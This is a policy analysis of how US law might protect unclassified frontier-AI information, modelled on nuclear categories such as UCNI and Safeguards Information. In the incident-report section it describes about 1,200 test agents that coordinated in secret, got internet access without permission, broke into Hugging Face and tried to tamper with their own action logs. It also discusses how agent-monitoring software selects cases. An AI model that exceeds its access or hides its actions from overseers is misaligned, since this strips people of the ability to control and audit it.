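Those reviewers came to a firmer conclusion than the committee. In February 1995 DOE had asked Albert Narath to lead a review of everything it classified or controlled. Seven working groups of people with security clearances reviewed about 50 headquarters guides, and the steering group also invited public comments. Environmentalists, historians and others wanted DOE to release much more, but generally agreed that it should keep protecting critical details of weapon design.

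The final report, dated January 1997, described UCNI as confusing to apply. By then, UCNI mainly covered security, nuclear materials production, nuclear power production and nuclear weapons. The inclusion of nuclear power is surprising, because Congress had limited UCNI to defence programmes in 1983, but the reviewers may have meant military reactors. They thought the best argument for keeping UCNI was the need to share sensitive material with people without clearances, such as law enforcement officials. They therefore recommended limiting it to "nuclear safeguards and physical security information that is clearly unclassified".

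The reviewers estimated that this would reduce the number of documents marked UCNI by 80 per cent. If they were right, about four in five documents in a category created mainly to protect facilities from attack were there for some other reason. The estimate is the best available evidence of how far UCNI had spread, but the Department of Energy's report does not give the number of documents or explain how the reviewers reached it. Most of the officials who marked those documents may still have been applying the department's guidance correctly, since it covered technology as well as security.

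The reviewers' general account of secrecy supports the recommendation. They wrote that good security can completely protect information that results from human decisions, such as the date of a shipment, because an enemy can learn it only through spying or a leak. Secrecy about a fact of nature can at most gain time, because any skilled scientist may discover it. Technical methods are somewhere in between, since a competitor may find the same method or a different one that works just as well.

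Guard schedules and alarm layouts are like shipment dates in this respect, so even a fairly light control may be worthwhile for them. But other countries can independently work out much of the technology that DOE had added to UCNI, and the control burdens honest engineers every time they need that technology.

DOE did not adopt the recommendation. Its 2008 regulation still covers the design of facilities, as well as weapon information that was once Restricted Data. But in the Federal Register summary of its 2007 proposal, DOE indirectly admitted overuse by writing that it wanted "to prevent overly-broad application of UCNI controls". DOE gave no count of documents marked wrongly, but it did report that Reviewing Officials had misunderstood their role and that staff had widely misused the "May Contain UCNI" stamp.

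DOE thus treated overuse chiefly as a problem of unclear rules. It gave its staff firmer definitions and a simpler procedure, which should prevent some mistakes in borderline cases. The 1997 reviewers had also blamed the category's scope. Better definitions would not remove a document about uranium enrichment from the category if officials had marked it as DOE intended.

### Too little protection

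The 1997 reviewers also warned that UCNI did not protect information well enough. They wrote that the measures for Confidential information were far stronger, and that UCNI and Official Use Only could protect information from a FOIA request but could not be expected to protect it from a determined adversary. Their example was the case of the non-citizen preparing a bid, a gap that DOE closed in 2008.

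The reviewers advised keeping information classified if national security required the government to withhold it. They said officials considering declassification should not assume that UCNI would protect the information afterwards. Classification could at least delay an adversary, but "no delay can be expected when the information is unclassified", and the growth of worldwide communications made instant disclosure a real possibility.

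Officials may apply UCNI both to information that needs no protection and to information that needs much stronger protection. An official who hesitates to publish a harmless report may mark it UCNI to be safe, while one under pressure to declassify a dangerous report may accept UCNI as a compromise. DOE could reduce both errors by using UCNI only for information that people without clearances have to see, which is roughly what the reviewers recommended.

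### No measured error rate

Neither agency seems to have published how often SGI or UCNI markings are wrong, and the rate would be difficult to measure. Under the text DOE published in 2007, nobody has to review a document for UCNI if it went into permanent files before 22 May 1985 and stays there, so DOE may not know how many such documents it has. For SGI, companies do much of the marking and keep the documents on their own premises.

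Between 2000 and 2005, DOE's Office of Classification carried out 34 inspections of DOE sites and checked more than 12,000 documents for classification errors. GAO reported in 2006 that the inspectors found only 20 misclassified documents, or about one in 600, and none at 25 sites. Most of the 20 were right to be classified but had the wrong level or category.

The results for Los Alamos National Laboratory were less reassuring. In May 2005 inspectors examined 314 classified documents there and found 4 misclassified. They also read 135 newly created unclassified documents, and one of these, in the laboratory's technical library, contained classified information about nuclear weapons. This kind of error worried GAO most because the public might find such a document in a library or on a website.

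The inspectors did not choose the documents at random. At some sites they had free access to the files, but at others site officials chose the documents for them, and the inspection reports did not disclose this. Those officials could have withheld the worst files. GAO recommended consistent selection procedures and fuller disclosure, and DOE agreed.

GAO was also worried that in October 2005 DOE had moved inspections from its classification experts to an office mainly responsible for physical security. Inspections then stopped until February 2006. GAO thought that training, detailed guides and regular inspections had worked well together before the move, and the National Archives office that oversees classified information had rated DOE's programme among the best in the government.

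None of these figures can be applied to UCNI or SGI. UCNI officials also work from guides, but the confusion DOE described in 2007 suggests they may have used those guides less accurately. Company staff who are not required to have training make many of the SGI decisions.

Even a reliable error rate would only partly measure overuse, because comparing documents with a guide shows whether officials followed it, but not whether the guide controls too much. The latter is difficult to judge. Many of the people Meridian interviewed thought that DOE classified far too much, but they could not agree on what it should release.

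## Choosing the legal authority for an AI category

An agency that wants to control unclassified AI information needs legal power to refuse FOIA requests for it and to penalise people outside the government who leak it. Sections 147 and 148 of the Atomic Energy Act gave the NRC and DOE these two powers over nuclear information, but no federal agency seems to have both over AI information.

Congress could supply them in three ways, each of which has a nuclear model:

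| Legal basis | Nuclear model | Information it would reach | What federal law lacked in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties attached to a licence or registration | SGI | What registered developers create, and copies that others receive from them | A licence or register |
| Control of government information | UCNI | What the government owns, commissions or receives | A FOIA exemption and penalties written for AI |
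| A statute that covers private information directly | Restricted Data | Everything on the listed subjects, whoever holds it | The statute itself |

Nobody seems to have published an AI proposal modelled on section 147 or 148, so a drafter has to infer the details from the nuclear rules.

### Whether developers need a federal licence

Frontier developers do not need a federal licence to train or release a model, although export controls may require one to send some technology abroad. The closest thing to a licence is in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and under which developers may give the government early access to their most capable models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order aims to protect government systems from AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security. Tech Policy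 Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that early access is voluntary under the order, which does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing".

In practice, developers may have little choice about government review. The government asks them to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, and the White House does not plan to publish the details of its review, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, wrote that the process seemed to have no legal basis beyond government pressure, and that an export control order had shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing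 system.

Informal pressure would be a poor basis for an AI category. The government can put pressure on a company that wants to release a model, but not on a former employee who has left with the company's security plan. Section 147 would apply to a former nuclear plant employee who did the same. Informal pressure also gives an agency no grounds to refuse a FOIA request.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not fill these gaps. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the results. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*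 (Hindustan Times) reports that the one-page document is not legally enforceable, though its terms could later become law.

Published accounts of the accord describe no rules on confidentiality, but the accord makes such rules more useful because an outside evaluator can hardly test a company's safeguards without learning how they work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor, so each company will presumably write its own confidentiality terms. If an evaluator leaked a report, the company could sue for breach of contract, but the contract would not bind a stranger who obtained a copy. Trade secret law might help the company against that person, but only if the report counted as a trade secret.

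### Duties attached to a registration

Congress could create a list of companies for an SGI-style category without licensing them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would create such a list. Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and pay a fee before they could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement would identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. A company that failed to file could be fined $10,000 a day.

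Under the registration clause, the Under Secretary could not refuse to register a company because its security was poor, whereas a licensing agency could refuse it a licence. This difference matters little for controlling information, because a register, like the NRC's licences, would identify the companies that hold the information. An AI statute could then cover "a registered developer's" detailed security measures. It would also have to bind everyone who receives the information, because otherwise a developer's security contractor could publish the developer's plans.

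Congress could instead define the covered companies by size, without a register. The duties would be the same, but the agency would have to find out for itself which companies had them.

Either way, the definition determines how much information the category misses. Under the bill, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A new company that spent $600 million and found a much cheaper way to train models would not have to register, even if its unpublished method were more valuable than anything its registered rivals had.

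The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could extend the definition to cover them.

The timing of registration would also be a problem. The duty to register would begin a year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualified as large, whichever was later. A growing company would therefore hold sensitive information for months without being on the register. Congress closed a similar gap in the SGI fingerprinting rules in 2005. An AI statute could close this one by applying from the day a company starts a training run above the threshold.

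The bill already has some rules on confidentiality. A developer could redact its published reports to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Large developers would also send confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The Under Secretary would have to restrict the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know".

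These rules restrict what the government does with the information but leave the company free to disclose it. A developer could publish its own security plan without breaking them. To make them more like the SGI rules, Congress would have to add a duty to protect certain information and penalties for failing to do so.

The bill would also license some auditors. Each very large developer (revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years) would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". This organisation would see unredacted records, and its subcontractors would take on the same confidentiality duties. Congress could therefore attach SGI-style rules to the auditors' licences even if it never licensed developers. Those rules would cover the outsiders who see the most, but not the developer's own staff.

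The best argument for building on a register is that it would cover information that private companies create, without restricting independent researchers. The main drawback is that Congress would have to create a permanent regulatory relationship with the developers. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes going as far as licensing. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that AI poses too wide a range of risks for one licensing body to manage, and that industry or its opponents could put political pressure on that body.

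His objection is much stronger against an agency that decides who may build a model than against one that keeps a list of who does. But if the listed companies also had a duty of secrecy, the agency would have some of the power that worries him, because it would decide what they could publish.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it was still in committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in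 January, members will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects more such legislation but warns that divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closer to the NRC's system. It would pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Approval at deployment would come late for controlling information, because by then a company would have had its training methods and acceleration metrics for months.

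### What state laws add

California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 does not require developers to register, but New York's RAISE Act will when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they explain the redactions and keep the original text for five years. It also requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The federal bill's terms are very similar. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan groups Illinois's SB 315 with the other two state laws as a closely related frontier safety statute.

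California's redaction rule allows companies to keep information secret but, unlike the SGI rules, does not require them to. A California developer may therefore publish its security arrangements.

Sharing reports with state officials also creates a problem for a federal category, because FOIA applies only to federal agencies. The U.S. House bill would let state attorneys general receive the confidential reports that developers send to the Under Secretary. A newspaper that could not get a report from the federal government might request a copy from a state whose public records law has a weaker exemption. A federal statute could prevent this by stating that its protection applies to copies in state files.

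A drafter also cannot assume that federal law will replace the state laws. The July bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. But Lau and colleagues describe a Politico report that Trahan's new version would override only less strict state laws.

### Information in the government's hands

A category modelled on UCNI would cover only the government's AI work, including work under contract, and not developers' own files. Congress could also extend the category to anything that companies submit to their regulator.

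This information may soon include acceleration metrics. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. An agency that collected such figures from five companies would know which was ahead and by how much. A foreign government could not learn this from any single company, so the agency's file would be more sensitive than any one submission.

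The best argument for this approach is that it protects information at the point where the law requires a company to share it. It also restricts very little private speech, because people outside the government may still discuss their own work freely. Its main weakness is that it protects only the government's copy. A spy could still try to steal a developer's training methods from the developer, and a developer's employee who leaked them would not break the category's rules.

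The statute should make clear that it controls only the agency's copy of the information a company reports, not the underlying facts. DOE's definition of government information leaves this point uncertain. Without that clarity, a company that reported its research speed to a regulator might need permission to tell its own investors.

Congress would also have to write the FOIA exemption explicitly, because a general instruction to keep reports safe is unlikely to be enough in a statute passed since 2009. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act creates the confidential reports on incidents and internal use and limits access to them, but it does not mention FOIA. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill, describes a FOIA exemption for assessment reports and supporting material sent to the Under Secretary. Those seem to be the verification organisations' reports, so a drafter should check that the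 exemption also covers developers' own submissions.

### What a CUI label can do

An agency might try to avoid all this by marking AI information as Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). The National Archives runs the CUI programme under an executive order of November 2010 and a rule that took effect in November 2016. It gave agencies common rules for marking, storing, sharing and decontrolling sensitive information, replacing the confusing labels that each agency had made up.

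CUI rules apply only where a law, regulation or government-wide policy already requires or permits an agency to protect the information. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires the programme's public registry to cite that authority for every category. The National Archives does not appear to have added an AI category recently, since the newest change logged in a June 2026 copy of its *CUI Registry* dates from September 2022.

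SGI and UCNI both have entries in the registry, but their force comes from the Atomic Energy Act. A weaker nuclear category shows the difference:

| Registry entry | Main authority | Sanctions listed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Information | The NRC's security regulations, 10 CFR Part 73 | 10 CFR 73.81 |
| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information | Section 148 and DOE's regulation, 10 CFR Part 1017 | Penalties in both |
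| Nuclear Security-Related Information | The NRC's general power to regulate nuclear material | None |

The SGI row comes from the National Archives' *CUI Category*, which has a separate page for each kind of information. Its page on Nuclear Security-Related Information describes details that could help a terrorist but are neither SGI nor classified, such as the exact location and quantity of some radioactive material.

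Suppose a company stores radioactive sources in a warehouse and sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a drawing of their locations. If the drawing falls into this weaker category, NRC staff have to mark it and lock it up. But the NRC's *Controlled Unclassified Information Program* (2021) explains that a CUI marking does not prevent release under FOIA. To withhold the drawing from someone who requests it, staff must still find an exemption that covers it. If the drawing were SGI, section 147 would provide one.

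The label does even less to control the company's own copy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) policy statement excludes from CUI any information that a private body keeps in its own systems, unless it came from the government or the body created or held it for the government. Outsiders who receive CUI have to follow the rules only if they have agreed to. *NRC Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Program* (2021), an internal directive, requires managers to have such agreements in place "whenever feasible" before they share CUI with a licensee or a state.

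The president could probably create a CUI category for acceleration metrics without Congress, because a government-wide policy is enough to support one. Officials and contractors would then have to protect the government's copies. The developer could still publish the same figures, and its employees could leak them without breaking any CUI rule. FOIA's exemption for confidential commercial information would often protect what a company had submitted, but might not protect an official's own analysis of which company was ahead.

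CUI would be more useful after Congress passed a statute. An agency could then adopt the programme's existing markings, computer security standards, training and self-inspections, and write special rules only where AI information needed them. The NRC does this with SGI, a form of CUI that is still subject to the stricter handling rules in Part 73.

### A statute that covers private information directly

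Congress could also list certain AI subjects and control information about them wherever it is, without a register and regardless of who paid for the research. Restricted Data works this way for nuclear weapons, but an AI statute could omit the security clearance requirement. Omitting it would matter because, according to Ball, foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier developers.

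The best argument for a direct statute is that it leaves the fewest gaps. It would cover a company that spends $600 million, a university laboratory and a group of volunteers who publish their models. This coverage could matter if a single method made a dangerous model cheap enough for many people to build, because controls on the largest developers would do little once someone else had published the method.

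The main drawback of a direct statute is that it could restrict people who have never dealt with the government or a frontier developer. Suppose a doctoral student finds a way to train a model with half the usual computing power. She could publish it under a registration-based category, because she did not get it from a registered developer, but a direct statute that listed training methods might restrict her notes before she knew the law applied to her. She would have a strong free speech argument, and the courts have never settled whether the government can enforce the Restricted Data rules against a similar discovery.

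The list of subjects would also be hard to maintain. An AI list would be out of date within a few years if officials could not add subjects, as with Restricted Data. If Congress let an agency add them, the list could keep up with the research, but the agency could also extend it, as DOE extended UCNI from security to technology.

A narrower statute could cover only information that came from a developer, directly or through other people. It would bind the former employee but not the student. It would therefore no longer stop independent publication, and stopping that is the main reason to prefer a direct statute to a register.

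### Proposals and objections

Many of the proposals published in 2026 would make AI research more visible. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues explain that the Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, wants both the government and the public to see more of how companies automate their research. An AI category that let only officials see acceleration metrics would meet only half of that aim.

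The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes much further in its *Plan A*. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra 2026) describes the plan as an arms control agreement under which the United States and China would let each other see all their AI research. They could then discuss whatever looked dangerous and perhaps agree to ban it. A statute that made it a crime to show training methods to foreigners would obstruct such an agreement. Congress could allow for one by exempting treaty inspectors, much as the NRC exempts International Atomic Energy Agency representatives from its background checks for SGI.

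In *Locked Down*, Leicht objects to the gradual growth of state control over AI, including control of information. He accepts that the security risks are real and expects governments to take more control, but he worries that small, hurried measures, each reasonable in itself, could leave the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or political appointees. The growth of UCNI partly supports this worry.

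De Mooy suggests a way to limit this kind of discretion. The government has long published the technical thresholds at which export controls apply, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She wants the same for reviews of frontier models, so that developers know in advance whether a review will apply to them. For an AI category, the government could likewise publish the list of controlled subjects and the reasons for each, and keep secret only the details that would help a thief or a rival.

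## Writing the scope and harm test for AI information, with worked cases

Congress would have to decide what information an AI category covers, whichever legal basis it chose. The nuclear statutes list subjects, then allow control only where disclosure would make certain crimes more likely. A drafter can copy the list of subjects fairly easily, but the harm test is harder to copy because much of what frontier developers want to keep secret would not help anyone commit such a crime.

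### An illustrative test

The following text adapts sections 147 and 148 and DOE's UCNI regulation to AI. It is only an illustration, not a published proposal.

1. Subjects. The agency may control unclassified information about a frontier model only if the information describes in detail:
   - (a) how a developer protects the model's weights, or the computers that train and run it
   - (b) an unpublished method of training the model
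   - (c) how someone could use the model to make a weapon or attack computer systems.
2. Harm. The agency must find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm to public safety or national defence, by significantly increasing the likelihood of:
   - (a) theft or unauthorised release of model weights, by a person or an AI system
   - (b) sabotage of a frontier model or its computers
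   - (c) illegal production of a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or an illegal attack on computer systems that public safety depends on.
3. Exemptions. The agency may not control basic scientific information, or information about injury or loss that a model has caused to people outside the company.
4. Public domain. The agency may not control information that is publicly available, or that someone has worked out without using controlled information.
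5. Limits. The agency must apply the minimum restrictions needed. It may not use the category to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

The exemption for injury and loss corresponds to DOE's exemption for radiation exposure data. The public-domain rule is broader than DOE's, which exempts a published document but still lets DOE control the same fact in an unpublished one.

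The agency should also copy a caution from DOE's 2008 rule. The Secretary of Energy may add a substance to the definition of "nuclear material", but according to the Federal Register, doing so does not make all information about the substance UCNI. Likewise, most information about a frontier model would remain outside the category.

### Naming a harm that is already a crime

Sections 147 and 148 control information that would help someone steal plutonium or build a bomb, while other laws prohibit the acts themselves. An official reviewing a guard schedule therefore has a fairly narrow task. He must decide whether the schedule would help a thief or saboteur, and he can do this without judging which utility deserves to do well.

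Theft of model weights fits this pattern. Copying a developer's weights without permission normally breaks computer crime or trade secret laws, and the security plan that would help a thief is separate from the weights themselves.

Developers also worry about disclosures that would help a rival advance, which is a different kind of harm. A company that reads about a better training method and uses it has usually done nothing illegal. Almost any accurate account of how a successful laboratory works would help another laboratory a little, so a test that counted help to rivals as harm would cover almost all such accounts. It would also conflict with DOE's rule against using UCNI to restrain competition.

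A recent case suggests how much information such a standard could remove. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

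A government agency might apply the same standard more sparingly than Anthropic, which was protecting its own secrets under an agreement with METR. But the agency would depend on developers to explain which details were sensitive, and developers would have a commercial reason to name many.

Congress could try to solve the problem by naming the theft of training methods as a harm, since stealing a trade secret is already a crime, but that would make the test circular. The harm from disclosing a method would be the loss of the method, so nearly every valuable trade secret would meet the test.

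A harm test that named progress by a foreign government would not work much better. DOE can treat a foreign weapons programme as illegal production if it breaches a treaty, but no comparable treaty forbids a country from training a powerful AI model.

Congress could solve this more consistently by first prohibiting the dangerous conduct. If a law made it illegal to train certain models without approved safeguards, the AI category could list illegal training as a harm, much as section 148 lists illegal weapon production. The agency could then control information that would help someone break that law. Congress would already have decided openly which conduct was dangerous, and officials would not have to decide which company should stay ahead.

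### Methods that change within months

Nuclear subjects involve materials and facilities that change slowly. A plutonium reactor is recognisably the same kind of object after forty years. DOE can therefore manage with closed lists of facilities, although changing them is slow. The present lists took effect almost fifteen months after DOE proposed them in the Federal Register in September 2007.

AI development changed substantially within months in 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that tests meant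 to stay difficult for years were becoming too easy within months. A regulation that listed training techniques, or defined a dangerous model by its score on a particular test, could be out of date before it took effect.

A drafter is safer listing things that will still exist when the techniques have changed. The drafter can describe model weights, and the measures that protect them, without knowing how developers will train next year's models. The phrase "an unpublished method of training" will also last, but it is so broad that the agency would have to specify particular methods in guidance. The agency could revise guidance faster than a regulation, but DOE used the same freedom to extend the word "design" from the layout of its plants to general technology.

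### Knowledge that spreads

Much of what developers know about AI is already public. In 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a training method in *Nature* in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether its attempts succeed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the DeepSeek paper as an example of how recent models have improved at mathematics and coding. It also cites a May 2026 estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones.

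The leading developers also scored close to one another in March 2026. Stanford HAI reported that Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on a leaderboard that ranks models by human votes. Anthropic led with 1,503 points, and DeepSeek had 1,424.

This is only indirect evidence that rivals discover the same methods independently. Companies may also converge because researchers change jobs, read the same papers or train their models on other models' answers. The gap between open and closed models can also widen. Stanford HAI put the best closed model's lead at 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. These comparisons leave out models that developers use only internally. Even so, keeping a training method secret will probably delay rivals by months or a few years, not decades.

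Section 148 allows an agency to measure harm against a world in which nobody ever had the information. For AI, that comparison would often exaggerate the effect of disclosure. If a rival would find a method in six months anyway, publishing it today speeds the rival up by at most six months. The illustrative test therefore omits section 148's baseline and would require officials to consider what other people already know or are close to discovering.

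### Five items under the test

| Item | Is it a listed subject? | Would disclosure make a named act significantly more likely? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed security plan for model weights | Yes, 1(a) | Yes, theft | Controlled |
| Unpublished method that halves the computing needed | Yes, 1(b) | Usually not | Usually outside |
| Statement that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of research | No | No | Outside |
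| Report on an incident involving AI agents | Some technical details | Only through weaknesses that someone could still exploit | Mostly public |
| Result of a dangerous-capability test | Some test materials | Some test materials, but rarely the headline score | Score public, dangerous material controlled |

### A security plan for model weights

In a hypothetical case, a developer keeps the weights of its best model in two data centres. Its security plan names the employees who can unlock the files, maps the surrounding network and states how much data can leave in an hour before an alarm sounds. The plan is a detailed account of protective measures, so it falls under subject 1(a). A thief who knew the alarm's threshold could copy the weights slowly enough to avoid triggering it. No exemption applies, so the agency could control the plan.

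The nuclear rules give almost the same answer for a power plant. FindLaw's text of section 73.22 even lists passwords that are part of the physical security system. But section 147 covers measures for "physical protection", and a thief is more likely to take model weights over a network than to carry them out of a building. A drafter who copied that phrase unchanged could leave out network security, the most important part of the plan.

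General statements about security would stay outside the scope. For example, Anthropic has published figures on how it monitors its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to Mint, software checks every action before an agent takes it, and in August it blocked about one action in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

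An attacker might be interested to learn that people see so few cases, but he would not find out from the figures which actions the software would miss. He might find that out from the rules the software uses to choose cases, and the agency could control those.

### A method that halves the computing needed

Suppose a developer's researchers find a way to train a model of a given capability with half the usual computing power (an invented figure). The method is unpublished, so it falls under subject 1(b). Because the method would not help anyone steal weights or sabotage a data centre, the agency would have to show that it made an illegal weapon or cyberattack significantly more likely.

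For that to happen, someone would have to learn the method, obtain enough computers, train a dangerous model and then use it for an attack or give it to someone who would. Whether the saving matters depends on who else could then afford to train the model. If the cost fell from $300 million to $150 million, training would still be too expensive for most criminals and terrorists. If it fell from $2 million to $1 million, many more groups could afford it, and the agency would have a better case. Either way, the agency would also have to show that the model could give real help with a weapon or an attack.

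A method for purifying plutonium passes the test for nuclear information more easily than a general training method would pass the test for AI information, because plutonium is an essential part of some bombs. A general training method is just as useful for a harmless model, such as one that teaches French, so most such methods would fall outside the category, however valuable they were. Developers could still protect them as trade secrets.

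The exemption for basic science could produce odd results because DOE's version depends on the purpose of the research. A university that found the method while studying how models learn might be exempt, but a company that found it while building a product would not be. The public-domain rule would remove this difference as soon as the university published.

### The statement that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of research

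Anthropic reported this figure in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. "Leads" is AL4 on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Anthropic found no work at AL5.

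The 26 per cent figure does not describe a security measure, a training method or a way to misuse a model, so it falls outside the listed subjects. Congress could add acceleration metrics to the list, but the figure would still fail the harm test because it would not help anyone steal weights, sabotage a data centre or make a weapon.

The records behind the figure are more sensitive. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, Anthropic produced the figure from about 15,000 tasks, which it compiled from a sample of its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

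One of those task records might describe an unpublished training method or a gap in the company's security. The agency would have to judge such a record by its contents, as it would any other document. It could not withhold the 26 per cent figure merely because some of the records behind it were sensitive.

### A report on an incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Chan and colleagues summarise the incident, drawing partly on an investigation that METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published in August. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and obtained internet access without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

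This summary would be outside the category because it does not explain how to repeat the attack. A full report might also describe the exact fault that let the agents reach the internet. If the fault had not been fixed, a person or another AI system could exploit it, so the agency could control that part of the report.

The NRC makes a similar distinction for SGI. An uncorrected security defect is SGI, and anyone disclosing a corrected one must first consider whether other plants have similar systems. The AI agency should likewise check whether other developers use the same faulty software. Once they had all fixed it, the agency would usually have no reason to withhold the description.

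The exemption for injury and loss would let Hugging Face and its users learn what information the agents had taken. The ban on withholding information to prevent embarrassment would stop OpenAI or the agency from using the category to hide how many agents took part. Such bans are hard to enforce, so it would also help if investigators put exploitable faults in a separate annex. Then nobody would have to withhold the whole report because of one paragraph.

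### A dangerous-capability result

Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help someone produce a dangerous virus. The model answers 70 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 40 per cent for trained biologists (these figures are also invented). The agency would need to consider the score separately from the questions and answers.

An answer that set out a working laboratory procedure would fall under subject 1(c), and disclosing it could significantly increase the likelihood that someone would make a weapon. The agency could control the answer unless it merely repeated a published textbook.

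The model might also combine facts from fifty published papers into a procedure that nobody had published. Clause 4 of the illustrative test does not clearly cover this case, because every fact in the answer is public. A real statute should treat a new and dangerous combination of public facts as nonpublic. That rule would need careful limits, since most scientific review articles also combine published facts.

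The 70 per cent score contains no instructions for making anything. It might show an attacker which model to try, but if the model is on sale, he can find that out by using it. The score would therefore be outside the category, and the public could use it to judge whether the developer's safeguards were strong enough.

Scores for each step of the work are harder to judge. If they showed that the model was good at the one step where amateurs usually fail, an attacker could learn from them where to get the help he needed. The agency might then restrict the step scores and leave the total score public.

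Another reason for evaluators to keep test questions secret is that a developer could train a model on published questions, and the model might then score well without having the underlying skill. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it has nothing to do with theft, sabotage or weapons. Evaluators can protect harmless questions through contracts.

### Whether Congress should control acceleration metrics anyway

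Acceleration metrics fall outside the category under the nuclear test, but Congress could still write a new rule for them. The argument for one is that the metrics may reveal a company's strategy or intensify a race.

A company that knew which research tasks a rival had automated, and how much time this had saved, could copy the choices that worked. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar argument about the redactions to METR's findings. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details of exactly what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that revealing them risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He thought this would worsen the risks that worried METR.

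Even a figure that nobody could copy might make other companies or governments hurry. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might use very rapid AI progress to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might take or threaten pre-emptive action. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR findings led many people to expect faster progress, but he does not show that any company or government sped up as a result.

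Secrecy could also intensify a race, because a government that cannot see its rival's progress may assume the worst. Chan and colleagues seem to share this concern, since they recommend that countries consider sharing incident information and agreeing on norms for reporting early warning signs. A criminal ban on disclosing acceleration metrics would make such exchanges harder.

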